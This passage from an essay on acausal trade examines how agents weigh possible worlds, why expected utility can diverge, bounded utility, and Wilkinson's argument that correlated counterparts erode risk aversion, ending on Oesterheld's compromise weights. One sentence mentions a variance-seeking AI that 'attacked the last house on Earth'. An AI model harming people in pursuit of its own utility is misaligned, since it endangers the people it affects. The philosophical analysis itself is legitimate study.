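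The same comment points out that exponential agents may not have a finite expected utility. Suppose the universe has size 1 with probability ½, size 2 with probability ¼, and so on. A linear party that controls every such universe has an expected utility of 2. For an exponential party whose utility doubles with each unit, every possible size adds 1 to the total, so the total grows without limit. A linear party has the same problem if the possible sizes double each time the probability halves.

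## How to weigh worlds of different size and likelihood

The examples so far have assumed a weight for each world. A real agent would need a way to set these weights, which affect how much it should give up in its own world and help determine whether its expected utility is finite.

### What a weight might mean

Dai's post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four ways to interpret the weight an agent gives a possible world. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weight is the agent's confidence that the given world is the real one. Perhaps all of them are real, and the weight is the agent's confidence of living in that world. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and the weight measures how real that world is, which some people call "reality fluid". Or the weight may be how much the agent cares about what happens there.

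Suppose an agent with linear utility lives in a world of weight 0.1 and its partner lives in one of weight 0.9. Before the agent knows where it lives, it values a unit in the partner's world as much as nine units in its own, whatever the weights mean. If the weights are beliefs about which world is real, or about where the agent is, they become 1 and 0 once it learns its location. It will then give up nothing, unless it is updateless and so keeps using the old weights, or has some separate reason to care about the other world. If the weights measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it, they stay the same after it learns its location, and it should still be willing to give up as many as nine units at home for one unit there. For the same reason, its partner would want at least nine units for each one it gave.

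Dai thinks that all four readings are arbitrary. The initial weights should represent total ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains information that has to come from somewhere. Equal weights are impossible, because infinitely many equal weights cannot sum to 1. Dai leans towards the fourth reading, since people may have arbitrary values, but admits that it adds another hard problem about values to the existing ones.

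### Branches and programs

Physics provides weights for quantum branches. It assigns each branch an amplitude, and the Born rule takes the square of the amplitude's size as the probability of that outcome. A measurement on one particle can produce two branches with weights 0.9 and 0.1, although counting branches would give each a half. Price (2008) reports that critics of the many-worlds interpretation have long said it can't make sense of probability when every outcome happens, or at best can't explain why probability should follow the Born rule. On one view, described by the philosopher David Wallace, the agent will have several descendants whose interests conflict when a bet pays in only one branch, so the agent must decide how much priority each one gets. If the Born rule determines these priorities, agents who agree about the physics will also agree about the weights.

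Physics provides no such weights for separate universes with different laws. The usual proposal is to favour simpler universes. The universal prior treats each world as the output of a computer program and gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) gives the example of a law of nature under which the sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. The exception makes the program longer. If it takes 20 extra bits, the weight falls by a factor of about a million.

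The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. As Matolcsi points out, on a sufficiently odd machine, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room can be described by a very short program. Switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor, and enough evidence outweighs that factor. But nobody has unlimited evidence, and there is none about worlds that nobody can observe.

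A variant called UDASSA (for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption") also distributes each universe's weight among the places and moments inside it. A moment gets more weight if a short program can generate its universe and locate the moment within it. UDASSA helps with Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in the random motion of atoms long after the stars have died. If the universe lasts forever, there may be infinitely many of them for every ordinary brain, but under UDASSA their total weight is finite.

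If places that are easier to locate get more weight, an agent can change its own weight. In Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), a civilisation builds a bigger obelisk than any of its rivals, which makes it easy to locate and so raises the weight of everything that happens there. If its rivals respond in the same way, they all waste resources on obelisks. An agreement to stop could itself be a trade. The post *PSA* makes a related objection, that a simplicity prior seems to require caring more about people who are easier to find.

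Scott Garrabrant keeps the preference for simplicity but drops the reality fluid. In his view, the agent cares more about simpler worlds. The calculations stay the same, but the weights are now preferences, so someone who doesn't care about simplicity has no reason to adopt them. Matolcsi, for example, gives simplicity only about 0.1% of his initial concern and says he could as easily care about the most dramatic worlds. He still acts mostly as if the world runs on simple laws, because what he observes suggests that he has little influence over the dramatic worlds.

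### When expected utility is finite

The weights and the curve together determine whether expected utility is finite. Suppose world n has size n, for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and the agent controls every world. The table gives the agent's world-by-world utility for two sets of weights. In the last column, the factor 6/π² makes the weights sum to 1.

| Utility of a world of size n | Weights 2⁻ⁿ | Weights (6/π²)/n² |
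|---|---|---|
| √n | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| n | 2 | infinite |
| n² | 6 | infinite |
| 2ⁿ | infinite | infinite |

The weights 2⁻ⁿ, from the earlier example with a linear and an exponential party, give a finite sum for any power of n. The weights in the last column shrink more slowly. When they are multiplied by n, the sum is a multiple of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit, so only powers of n below 1 give a finite sum.

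A concave utility function doesn't by itself keep the weighted sum of utilities finite. Suppose the worlds have sizes 4, 16, 64 and so on, with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If an agent's utility is the square root of a world's size, each world adds exactly 1 to the sum, so the sum is infinite. The same can happen with any utility function that rises without limit, because the sizes can always grow fast enough to cancel the shrinking weights.

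An agent with infinite expected utility can't work out how much to give up in a trade. If it gave away 99% of every world in the last column of the linear row, its expected utility would still be infinite, so it can't tell how much the 99% was worth.

Pooled utility behaves differently because the agent adds the weighted amounts before it applies the curve. With weights 2⁻ⁿ, the weighted total is 2, so even the exponential agent has a finite utility of 2² = 4. With the slower weights, the total is infinite, and no curve can rank options whose totals are infinite. Even a bounded curve would give them all its maximum value.

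### Short programs for enormous worlds

Weighting worlds by simplicity is especially troublesome because a short program can describe an enormous world. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc proved that under such weights, a computable utility function has a finite expected value if and only if it is bounded.

A simple version of the argument uses world sizes. For each k, take the largest finite world that a program of k bits can generate. Its weight is roughly 2⁻ᵏ, but its size grows faster than any computable function of k. For every large enough k, the size exceeds 4ᵏ, so a square-root agent gets at least 1 unit of expected utility from that world, and the sum over all k is infinite. The sum is also infinite for a logarithmic agent, because the sizes eventually exceed e^(2ᵏ) too.

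de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents choosing policies, provided that their utility is unbounded and computable and depends only on what they perceive. Such agents can't use expected utility to choose between policies. Agents that trade acausally care about things they will never perceive, so this theorem doesn't cover them directly. de Blanc says that the outcome then depends on the particular utility function. But the argument from world sizes doesn't mention perception, so it is still a problem for an agent that counts resources everywhere.

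One way to keep expected utility finite is to consider fewer worlds, though the agent would need a reason to exclude the rest. Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. In de Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded and its expected value is finite, but the agent would prefer a long stretch of random noise to almost anything else. De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

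### Putting a ceiling on utility

A ceiling makes world-by-world utility finite for any weights that sum to 1. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises one of the independent arguments for a ceiling, by the economist Robert Aumann. Without a ceiling, for any chance of success, however tiny, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it.

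Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that physics allows any decision to affect only a finite amount of value, because the reachable universe contains finite matter and can store finite information. They calculate that the space humanity could reach in 100,000 years could hold about 10¹³⁴ bits. But they consider only one universe with physics as currently understood. An agent that weighs many universes needs a single ceiling that applies to all of them, not just a separate ceiling for each.

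Expected value can be undefined even when every outcome is finite, if the outcomes have no common limit. In the Pasadena game, the outcomes are worth 2 with probability ½, −2 with probability ¼, 8/3 with probability ⅛, and so on, so they contribute 1, −½, ⅓, −¼, … to the expected value. Added in that order, the contributions come to about 0.69, but taking two positive terms for each negative one gives about 1.04, and other orders can give any total. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that humanity's prospects have a similar problem. One solution he considers is an attitude to risk that replaces such prospects with ones whose expected value is well defined. For this to work, the agent's utility has to flatten out for both large gains and large losses. A curve that is concave everywhere fails because it makes large losses count at least in proportion to their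 size.

A ceiling also changes how an agent trades. Suppose its utility from x units in a world is x/(x + 1,000). The first 1,000 units take it halfway to the ceiling, while going from a million units to a billion adds only about 0.001. Like the size-blind party in the earlier bargain, it would give up its share of the largest worlds for little in return. Choosing the constant 1,000 is therefore an important decision about values, and it can't be derived from the mathematics.

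### Counting weighted resources

A linear agent can stay linear if it counts resources by weight instead of quantity. UDASSA provides suitable weights. If the weights of all places and moments sum to 1, and each has a value of at most 1 before weighting, the agent's linear pooled utility can't exceed 1, even across a cluster of enormous worlds.

But the agent no longer values size for its own sake. If two universes have equal weight and one has a hundred times as many stars, each star in the larger universe gets, on average, a hundredth as much weight. Tom, the utilitarian who paid Eve for influence in a vast universe, would have no reason to if he valued resources this way.

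In Matolcsi's version, the agent cares about several distributions of worlds and moments at once, and the utility available from each is limited. He might put 2% of his concern on a distribution that covers all of space and discounts later times. Filling that distribution with joy would earn the full 2%, and discovering a hundred times as many stars would not raise it to 200%. A religion with a weight of 1 in 20,000 likewise can't outweigh everything else by promising an infinite reward. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* accepts that these limits depend on personal judgement. The limits also let Matolcsi dismiss tricks such as the obelisks without precisely defining a trick.

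### Comparing infinite worlds by region

A single universe may contain infinite value even if the agent is certain about everything in it. Ordinary addition then says that one more happy life makes no difference, since the total is infinite either way. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, sets out a principle called Expansionism that compares such outcomes, and uses it in an argument about risk aversion. Let V_a(x) and V_b(x) be the value at spacetime point x in outcomes W_a and W_b, and let E(r, x₀) be the region within distance r of point x₀. Then W_a is better than W_b if, for every x₀, there is some r′ such that for all r > r′,

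Σ_{x ∈ E(r, x₀)} (V_a(x) − V_b(x)) > 0.

If instead, for every x₀, there is some r′ beyond which this sum is always exactly 0, the outcomes are equally good.

Suppose we give up 1 unit here and a partner in a distant galaxy produces 2 for us. Total value is infinite with or without the trade, but every region large enough to include both places gains 1 unit. The trade is therefore an improvement under expansionism, even without weights.

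It leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. If the differences, moving outwards from some point, are +1, −2, +2, −2, +2 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and −1, so neither outcome ranks as better. Wilkinson shows that the same thing generally happens when infinitely many agents choose between two gambles with equal expected value, because the running difference keeps returning to zero.

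A more basic difficulty for acausal trade is that expansionism needs distances. A comment on the essay *On Infinite Ethics* points out that expansionism assumes a particular causal structure, which we know only from observing our universe. A region expanding around us can take in distant galaxies, but there is no spatial distance between two quantum branches or between universes with different laws. Expansionism can therefore assess trades within one infinite universe, but assessing trades between branches or separate universes still requires weights.

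*PSA* raises the possibility that an agent could do without weights and add up everything in every reality. This draws on Toby Ord's work with hyperreal numbers, a system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But the result depends on the order of addition, as in the Pasadena game, and the post suggests that the only principled order may be one set by a universal machine, which would bring back a version of the simplicity prior. A commenter objected that counting can't replace probability even for a biased coin, which has two outcomes of unequal weight.

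### Whether any of these suits a convex agent

If a convex utility function increases anywhere, it eventually increases without limit, so an agent's bounded utility function can't be convex over every possible amount unless it is constant. The agent can be variance-seeking up to a certain amount, but its utility curve must flatten after that.

A bounded utility function can be convex throughout if it depends on the share of each world that the agent controls. For example, a paperclip AI that values the square of its share has a utility of at most 1, however large the worlds are. But this AI would give up all of a vast world to gain all of a tiny one with slightly greater weight.

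Pooling also works if the weighted total is finite, but convexity then makes no difference to an agent that knows its total. Expansionism can work for an agent that applies a convex curve to the resources at each place, because any finite region then contains a finite amount of utility. But expansionism compares definite outcomes, so it doesn't solve the original problem of an exponential agent that is unsure how large the universe is.

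### Trading on different weights

If weights are degrees of concern, two agents can disagree about them without either being mistaken, and they can trade as if they were betting. Suppose worlds A and B each contain 100 units, and Nora and Omar each control half of both. Nora gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, while Omar gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. Omar gives Nora some of his share of A in exchange for an equal amount of her share of B. The table shows their utilities in each world, with Nora's first.

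| Utility | No trade | 20 units for 20 | 50 units for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 7.07 / 7.07 | 7.79 / 7.21 | 8 / 6 |
| x | 50 / 50 | 62 / 54 | 80 / 60 |
| x² | 2,500 / 2,500 | 4,100 / 3,300 | 8,000 / 6,000 |

Linear agents with the same weights would gain nothing from these exchanges, but Nora and Omar both gain. With convex utility, they gain even more from the full exchange, which leaves each with all of one world. With the square-root curve, Omar gains from the small exchange but loses from the full one, because it leaves him with nothing in A.

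Even two convex agents that each own a whole world can now trade. If Nora owned B and Omar owned A, they would swap, because each gives more weight to the other's world. The earlier conclusion that such agents have nothing to offer each other assumed they agreed on the weights.

Whether these gains are real depends on what the weights mean. If they are beliefs, or estimates of how real each world is, at least one trader is mistaken, as in any trade based on a disagreement about the odds. If A really has a weight of 0.8 and utility is linear, the full exchange lowers Omar's weighted utility from 50 to 20. If the weights are degrees of concern, no fact about the worlds can show that he made a mistake.

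A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why anyone with this freedom would care about worlds where things go badly, when it would be more pleasant to give all the weight to worlds that match their wishes. Dai replied that people don't do this because they care about the other worlds too. He asked whether the commenter would really start putting all his money into lottery tickets if convinced that all possible worlds were real. A comment on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* suggests a further limit, which is that a brain holds a finite amount of information and so can't distribute its concern over the multiverse arbitrarily.

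An agent that keeps changing its weights can also lose resources through trade. Suppose Nora has linear utility and makes the full exchange, so she holds all 100 units in A. She then changes her weights to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Her holdings are now worth 20 to her, so she would willingly give them all to Omar for 50 units in B, which are worth 40. She would end up with the 50 units in B that she started with, having lost her original 50 units in A for nothing. Even if an agent may choose its weights freely, it therefore has good reason to choose them only once.

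Two civilisations could disagree in this way even if both care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. If A's program is 20 bits shorter in one civilisation's programming language than in the other's, and B's program is the same length in both, they will differ by a factor of about a million in how they value A relative to B. Each would see a huge gain from trade entirely because they chose different programming languages.

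## Why many correlated counterparts wear away risk aversion

The trades described so far take each agent's attitude to risk as given. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, a 2022 working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Wilkinson argues that anyone who accepts evidential decision theory must in practice be risk-neutral, at least when deciding what is morally best. If so, agents who care about the total good in a large universe have little reason to trade for insurance or to seek out variance.

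### One rescue and a thousand

In Wilkinson's example, a rescuer can save one person from drowning for certain, or take a gamble that saves 38 people with probability 1/37 and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 38/37 ≈ 1.03 people on average, so a risk-neutral rescuer takes it. If her utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the certain rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has √38/37 ≈ 0.17, so she prefers the certain rescue.

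Now suppose she is an evidential decision theorist. Many agents elsewhere face similar choices and think much as she does, so if she gambles, she learns that many of them gamble too. A life saved in a distant galaxy counts morally as much as one saved here, so she should compare the total lives saved by n certain rescues with the total saved by n gambles. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles approaches the expected value, so for large n the gambles will almost certainly save more people.

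With 1,000 agents, the certain rescues have a utility of √1,000 ≈ 31.6 and the gambles about 31.9. The rescuer now gambles, although her utility function hasn't changed. She would switch to gambling somewhere between 350 and 400 agents.

An evidentialist might object, as in the smoking lesion case, that her evidence about her counterparts comes from her inclination to gamble, which she knows about before she acts. Wilkinson replies that similar agents also resemble her in how they respond to their inclinations, and that she learns how she responds only by choosing.

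The correlation can be weak. If her gambling makes each of Oesterheld's billion agents one percentage point more likely to gamble, and their choices and results are otherwise independent, she can expect about 270,000 more lives saved. With the square-root curve, the extra risk cancels out less than one of those lives.

### Risk-weighted utility

Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, is meant for people like Bob, who values every dollar equally but still avoids the coin flip. It keeps the utility function u for how much the agent values each outcome and adds a risk function r for how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better. If the possible utilities of an option O, from worst to best, are u₁, u₂, …, u_k, its value is

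REU(O) = u₁ + Σ_{j=2}^{k} (u_j − u_{j−1}) r(P(O ≥ u_j)).

The agent starts with the utility of the worst result and adds each successive improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a probability of ½ counts as only ¼, so the agent is more cautious.

The theory can represent preferences that expected utility can't, such as those in an example Buchak takes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function gives both preferences under expected utility. If r(p) = p² and u is the square root of the prize in millions, the risk-weighted values in the first choice are 0.022 for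 the 10% chance and 0.012 for the 11% chance. In the second choice they are 1 for the certain $1 million and 0.992 for the gamble, so both rankings match what people prefer.

For a rescuer who values every life equally but has the risk function p², the certain rescue is worth 1 and the gamble 38 × (1/37)² ≈ 0.03. To see what repetition does, note that p² is the probability that two independent attempts both succeed. An option's value is therefore the average result of the worse of two independent attempts. With n gambles, the totals from two attempts typically differ by an amount proportional to √n, and the gambles are worth about

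38n/37 − 3.48√n.

Under p², n gambles have an average advantage of n/37 over n certain rescues but carry a penalty of 3.48√n, so they are worth more only when n exceeds about 16,500. Wilkinson's claim that 1,000 repetitions are enough under both theories is right for the square-root curve but wrong for p², where 1,000 gambles are worth only about 917 certain rescues.

*Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, a companion paper by Wilkinson, contains a larger error of the same kind. It compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent with the risk function p² needs about 320,000 repetitions before it prefers the gamble, not the 11 that the paper gives. It values 11 gambles at only about 1.1 cures, far less than 11 certain cures. In both cases, the agent still eventually prefers the gamble, because the gamble's advantage grows with the number of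 repetitions, n, while the penalty for risk grows only with √n. The error therefore matters for thousands of correlated agents but not for billions.

### One lifetime or one universe

Philosophers have made similar arguments about the many choices in a single life. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that if rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, Buchak's theory recommends roughly the same choices as expected utility theory. The companion paper replies that risk aversion survives because some of the most important choices come only once, such as Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. Someone near the end of her life also has few gambles left whose results could average out.

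The evidential version of the argument is harder to escape than the version about a single life. A choice that comes once in a lifetime may come up for a vast number of agents elsewhere. The single-life version also needs a rule that links today's choice to later ones, such as always acting on the plan that is best overall. An evidentialist doesn't need that rule, because a single choice is evidence about all the others.

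### When more agents make no difference

For any finite number of agents, some people will be cautious enough to refuse the gamble, and others would refuse it no matter how many agents there were.

A risk-averse agent always prefers the safer of two options with the same expected value. Suppose the choice is between saving one person for certain and an even chance of saving two people or nobody. With the square-root curve, 1,000 such coin flips are worth the certain rescue of about 999.75 people, and a million flips also fall short of their expected value by about a quarter of a life. The agent would still choose the certain rescues if the expected values were equal, but it would give up almost no expected value to avoid the risk.

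A second exception is constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that an agent's willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on how much it already has. An example is the utility function 1 − 2^(−v), where v is the number of lives saved. With 1,000 agents, the chance that every gamble fails is about one in 800 billion, but an agent with this utility function would still choose the certain rescues. The variance-seeking version is 2^x, the utility function of the AI that attacked the last house on Earth. Adding independent gambles never changes how that AI ranks them either.

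The exception is wider than Wilkinson's theorem implies. The theorem covers every utility function whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls, but an agent with utility −2^(−v) − 4^(−v) has falling absolute risk aversion and still refuses the gamble for every n, because its risk aversion never gets close to zero.

Whether the agent adds up results or averages them also matters. Wilkinson adds them, so the stakes grow with the number of agents. If the agent instead gives each of n worlds a weight of 1/n, it applies its utility function to the average result. The agent with utility 1 − 2^(−v) then accepts the gamble once there are about 480 worlds.

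Under Buchak's theory, the exception is a risk function that jumps at or near certainty. Suppose r(p) = p/2 for every probability below 1, and r(1) = 1. This agent halves the expected value of any gain it isn't certain to get, so it values n gambles at only about 0.51n, compared with n for n certain rescues.

World-by-world agents stay risk averse for a different reason. If the square-root curve applies to the lives saved in each world, the gamble is worth 0.17 per world and the certain rescue 1. A thousand worlds multiply both by a thousand, so these agents still prefer the rescue. Wilkinson excludes this view by assuming that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of everything in it. He expects average and egalitarian views to lead to similar results, because Tarsney and Thomas showed that these approach additive views in large worlds. But diminishing returns within each world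 are a claim about value, which repetition doesn't refute, so the case for insurance between worlds still holds if it rests on them.

### Infinitely many agents

Wilkinson's main argument relies on there being infinitely many correlated agents, as several leading cosmological theories imply. Both options may then save infinitely many people, so Wilkinson uses Expansionism to compare them by their difference in value within ever larger regions. The gambles gain an average of 1/37 of a life per agent, so with probability 1 they are better in every region beyond some size. This leaves the rescuer with a choice between a certain better outcome and a certain worse one. Any theory that prefers the better outcome in such a choice implies that she should gamble, even if it implies that she shouldn't for any finite number of agents.

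That last result is odd because an agent with utility 1 − 2^(−v) refuses the gamble if there are 10¹⁰⁰ agents but has to accept it if there are infinitely many. Wilkinson warns that infinite cases need not resemble large finite ones. If you start with a square one metre wide and repeatedly double its width and halve its height, its area stays at one square metre, but a line of infinite width and zero height does not have that area. He therefore relies on Expansionism instead of assuming that the finite results carry over. Someone who is confident about the finite cases could still take the change from refusal to acceptance as a reason to doubt the infinite comparison.

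Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many agents. If there are, gambling is infinitely better, and if not, it might be worse, but only by a finite amount. Wilkinson thinks that even a probability of 0.001 for the infinite case is enough to require risk neutrality. To avoid this conclusion, an agent would need a ceiling on its utility or a risk function that gives small probabilities no weight.

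Wilkinson considers these responses extreme. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that someone who prefers a modest certain good to a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large one must accept strange results, such as rankings that depend on events in ancient Egypt. But a ceiling on utility is also one of the standard ways to keep expected utility finite when worlds vary enormously in size. If infinite value puts an agent at its ceiling whichever option it chooses, the finite cases could still determine its choice. An agent that already has a ceiling would therefore not be adopting this response just to protect its risk aversion.

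### Counterparts who choose the opposite

Some agents may tend to do the opposite of what the rescuer does. If most of them did, even a risk-neutral rescuer would have to choose the certain rescue here, because that choice would be evidence that agents elsewhere gamble. Wilkinson thinks the rescuer should expect more agents to resemble her than to oppose her. She knows many people who reason roughly as she does, and it would be a surprising coincidence if agents elsewhere were different.

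Risk aversion still wears away when a minority of agents do the opposite of what the rescuer does. Suppose 60% of agents match her choice and 40% do the opposite. Out of 1,000 agents, 600 then gamble if she does and 400 if she doesn't, so her gambling is worth about 5.4 extra lives on average instead of 27. Yet a rescuer with the risk function p² needs fewer agents before she gambles, about 8,400 instead of 16,500. This is because choosing the certain rescue no longer avoids risk, since it is evidence that 40% of the others are gambling.

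### Risks that all the agents share

The most serious objection is that the results of the gambles may not be independent, as the law of large numbers requires in the form used so far. Wilkinson recognises this, because if a risky method works here, that is some evidence that it works elsewhere. He cites a theorem by Sergei Bernstein, under which the average still settles at the expected value if the variance is bounded and the covariance between results vanishes as they get further apart. He thinks the covariance condition is plausible, because what happens here should tell us less about places further away.

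But some correlations don't weaken with distance. Whether a mathematical problem has an efficient solution, or what a system needs in order to be conscious, may be the same everywhere. Agents who reason alike also tend to make the same mistakes. And an infinite universe should contain infinitely many nearly identical agents in nearly identical situations, whose results could stay correlated however far apart they are.

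The effect is easy to see if each result is the expected value plus a shared part with variance σ_c² and an independent part with variance σ_i². The average over n agents then has a variance of

σ_c² + σ_i²/n.

As n grows, the second term vanishes, but the first stays the same.

Suppose the rescue method relies on a theory that is equally likely to be true everywhere or false everywhere. If it is true, each gamble has a 2/37 chance of saving 38 people. If it is false, no gamble saves anyone. A single rescuer still faces a 1/37 chance of saving 38 people. The gamble's total variance is about 38, of which about 1.05 is shared and about 36.9 is independent. The table shows how many certain rescues per agent the gamble is worth.

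| Number of agents | Independent, √v | Independent, p² | Shared theory, √v | Shared theory, p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

If the gambles are independent, both kinds of agent value them at more than one certain rescue once there are enough agents. If the gambles all rely on the same theory, both kinds refuse however many agents there are. They no longer worry that their own attempt will fail by bad luck, but there is still an even chance that everyone's attempt will fail.

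Variance-seeking persists in the same way. Suppose the gamble has a 1/37 chance of saving only 36 people, so its expected value is below 1. An agent whose utility is the square of the total number of lives saved takes the gamble if it is the only agent. With independent results, it switches to the certain rescue once there are 640 agents, but if success depends on the shared theory, it keeps gambling however many agents there are.

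An evidentialist with many counterparts should therefore work out the expected result for each possible state of the shared facts, then apply her risk attitude to the spread between those results. She will be close to risk-neutral about a gamble that depends on local luck, but may be almost as cautious as before about one that depends on whether a general theory is true. Wilkinson's argument removes much of the risk from her decisions, but it doesn't make her risk-neutral about the rest.

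### Value that no choice affects

Correlation gives a causal decision theorist no reason to become less risk averse, and Wilkinson accepts that anyone who finds risk neutrality absurd could treat his argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory. But the argument may still matter to someone who is unsure which theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that even an altruist who is much more confident in causal decision theory should follow evidential decision theory when the two conflict, because correlated agents make the stakes much higher if the evidential theory is true.

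A separate argument applies to both causal and evidential theorists. A large universe contains a great deal of value that no choice here affects. If an agent's utility is a smooth function of the total value, a small gamble changes that total only slightly, so utility is nearly linear over the gamble's possible outcomes. The table shows the guaranteed gain that would be worth as much as an even chance of gaining 100 units, both for an agent with logarithmic utility and for one with linear utility and Buchak's risk function p².

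| Value in the background | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility with p² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 23.2 | 25 |
| 10,000 for certain | 49.9 | 25 |
| 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 | 49.9 | 49.3 |

(The last row assumes a bell-shaped distribution that is independent of the gamble.) The logarithmic agent becomes nearly risk-neutral once the background is large. A large but certain background doesn't change the second agent's choices, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't affect how the agent weighs probabilities. The second agent becomes nearly risk-neutral only when the background is so uncertain that the gamble hardly adds to the overall spread.

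Wilkinson proves versions of this for both theories and connects them with a more general result of Christian Tarsney's. When background uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels, so any plausible theory should prefer it. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) finds a related problem for Buchak's theory. Her model becomes risk-seeking when Allais's gambles include uncertainty about the wider world in one natural way.

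The background reduces risk aversion less when the stakes are high. With 10,000 units in the background, a 50% chance of gaining a million is worth only about 90,500 to the logarithmic agent, far below its average of 500,000. The effect also weakens if the gamble and the background depend on the same facts. For example, if the correct theory of consciousness determines both whether a local project does any good and how much good exists elsewhere, the project succeeds mainly in worlds that are already better. A world-by-world agent can also ignore the background in other worlds.

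### Caring about the difference one makes

The argument from background value assumes that the agent cares about how good the whole outcome is. Some people instead want to make a difference, and judge an act by how much better it makes the outcome than it would otherwise have been. Background value then cancels out and does not change their risk aversion.

Someone who is risk-averse about total value can make the opposite choice from someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes. Suppose a donor's world has a value of 100 in a normal year and 20 if there is an epidemic, which has a one in ten chance. Her money can add 1 for certain, or buy medicines that add 11 in an epidemic and nothing otherwise. If her utility is the square root of total value, she buys the medicines, with an expected utility of 9.56 against 9.50, because they help when the world is worst. If it is the square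 root of the difference she makes, she chooses the certain benefit, with 1 against 0.33. Wilkinson avoids this ambiguity by stipulating that everyone the rescuer fails to save will drown. Citing work by Hilary Greaves and colleagues, he notes that without this assumption, risk aversion doesn't settle what the rescuer should do.

Correlation can still affect someone who cares about making a difference, depending on what she counts as the difference she makes. If she counts everything her choice is evidence for, and epidemics strike different worlds independently, the medicines add 1.1 per world on average, so with enough counterparts she should buy them. If she counts only what she causes, she stays risk-averse however large the universe is. But then she has no reason to trade acausally, because nothing a partner does for her goals in another world counts as a difference she has made.

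## Setting the terms: a common objective, bargaining and doubtful partners

Agents that have a reason to trade must still decide how much each should do for the others. They can't negotiate, so each has to work out the terms alone and expect its partners to arrive at the same ones. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperating agents maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, each in its own world. The weights determine who gains and by how much.

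### Why the weights must match

Suppose Iris and Paul live in separate worlds, each with 100 units of resources. Both care about what happens in both worlds, and each goal has square-root returns within a world. The table shows their utilities under four sets of weights.

| Weights | Division of resources | Iris | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts only their own goal | 100 to the owner's goal | 10 | 10 |
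| Each gives their own goal double weight | 80 to the owner's goal, 20 to the other's | 13.42 | 13.42 |
| Both weigh the goals equally | 50 to each goal | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Both give Iris's goal double weight | 80 to Iris's goal, 20 to Paul's | 17.89 | 8.94 |

In the second row, Paul and Iris would both gain if each moved one unit to the other's goal. The move in Iris's world would add about 0.11 to Paul's utility and take about 0.06 from hers, and the move in Paul's world would have the same effects with their roles reversed. Such exchanges remain possible until both use the same weights.

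Oesterheld similarly argues that if two agents both favour their own goals, each will sometimes take a benefit of x for itself when it could have given the other slightly more than x. Both would do better if both gave. He was only moderately confident that biased weights always cause waste, and had no formal proof. Treutlein later supplied one for utilities that are sums of separate contributions from each world. If all the agents maximise a sum with the same positive weights, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no change could help one agent without hurting another. If their weights differ, the outcome is inefficient, provided that each agent can trade one goal off smoothly against another. If the set of options has sharp corners, slightly different weights may do no harm.

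A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why the objective should be a weighted sum. Suppose that the agents and the compromise all follow expected utility theory, and that the compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every agent does. The compromise must then be equivalent to maximising some weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

With separate contributions, each agent can pursue the common objective without knowing what the others are doing. This fails in Oesterheld's example of someone who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, to exist somewhere in the multiverse. A second proof would be worthless to them, so a partner would need to know whether anyone else was already working on one.

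The outcome in the last row of the table is efficient, but Paul does worse than he would alone. A shared objective prevents waste, but everyone has a reason to take part only if the weights are suitable.

### Utilities without a common unit

Multiplying every number in an agent's utility function by 100 doesn't change the preferences it represents, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the scales. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game in which three players share cake. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and has one strawberry cake.

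Suppose three players' utilities for s strawberry and v vanilla cakes are s + 2v, 4s + v and s + v. Maximising the plain sum gives all the strawberry cakes to the second player and all the vanilla to the first, so the third loses the only cake they had. Multiplying the second player's utility by 100, to 400s + 100v, leaves their preferences unchanged, but maximising the sum then gives them every cake. Yet some divisions help everyone. If the first player gets three vanilla cakes, the second gets one strawberry cake, and the third gets one of each, their utilities rise from 3, 3 and 1 to 6, 4 and 2.

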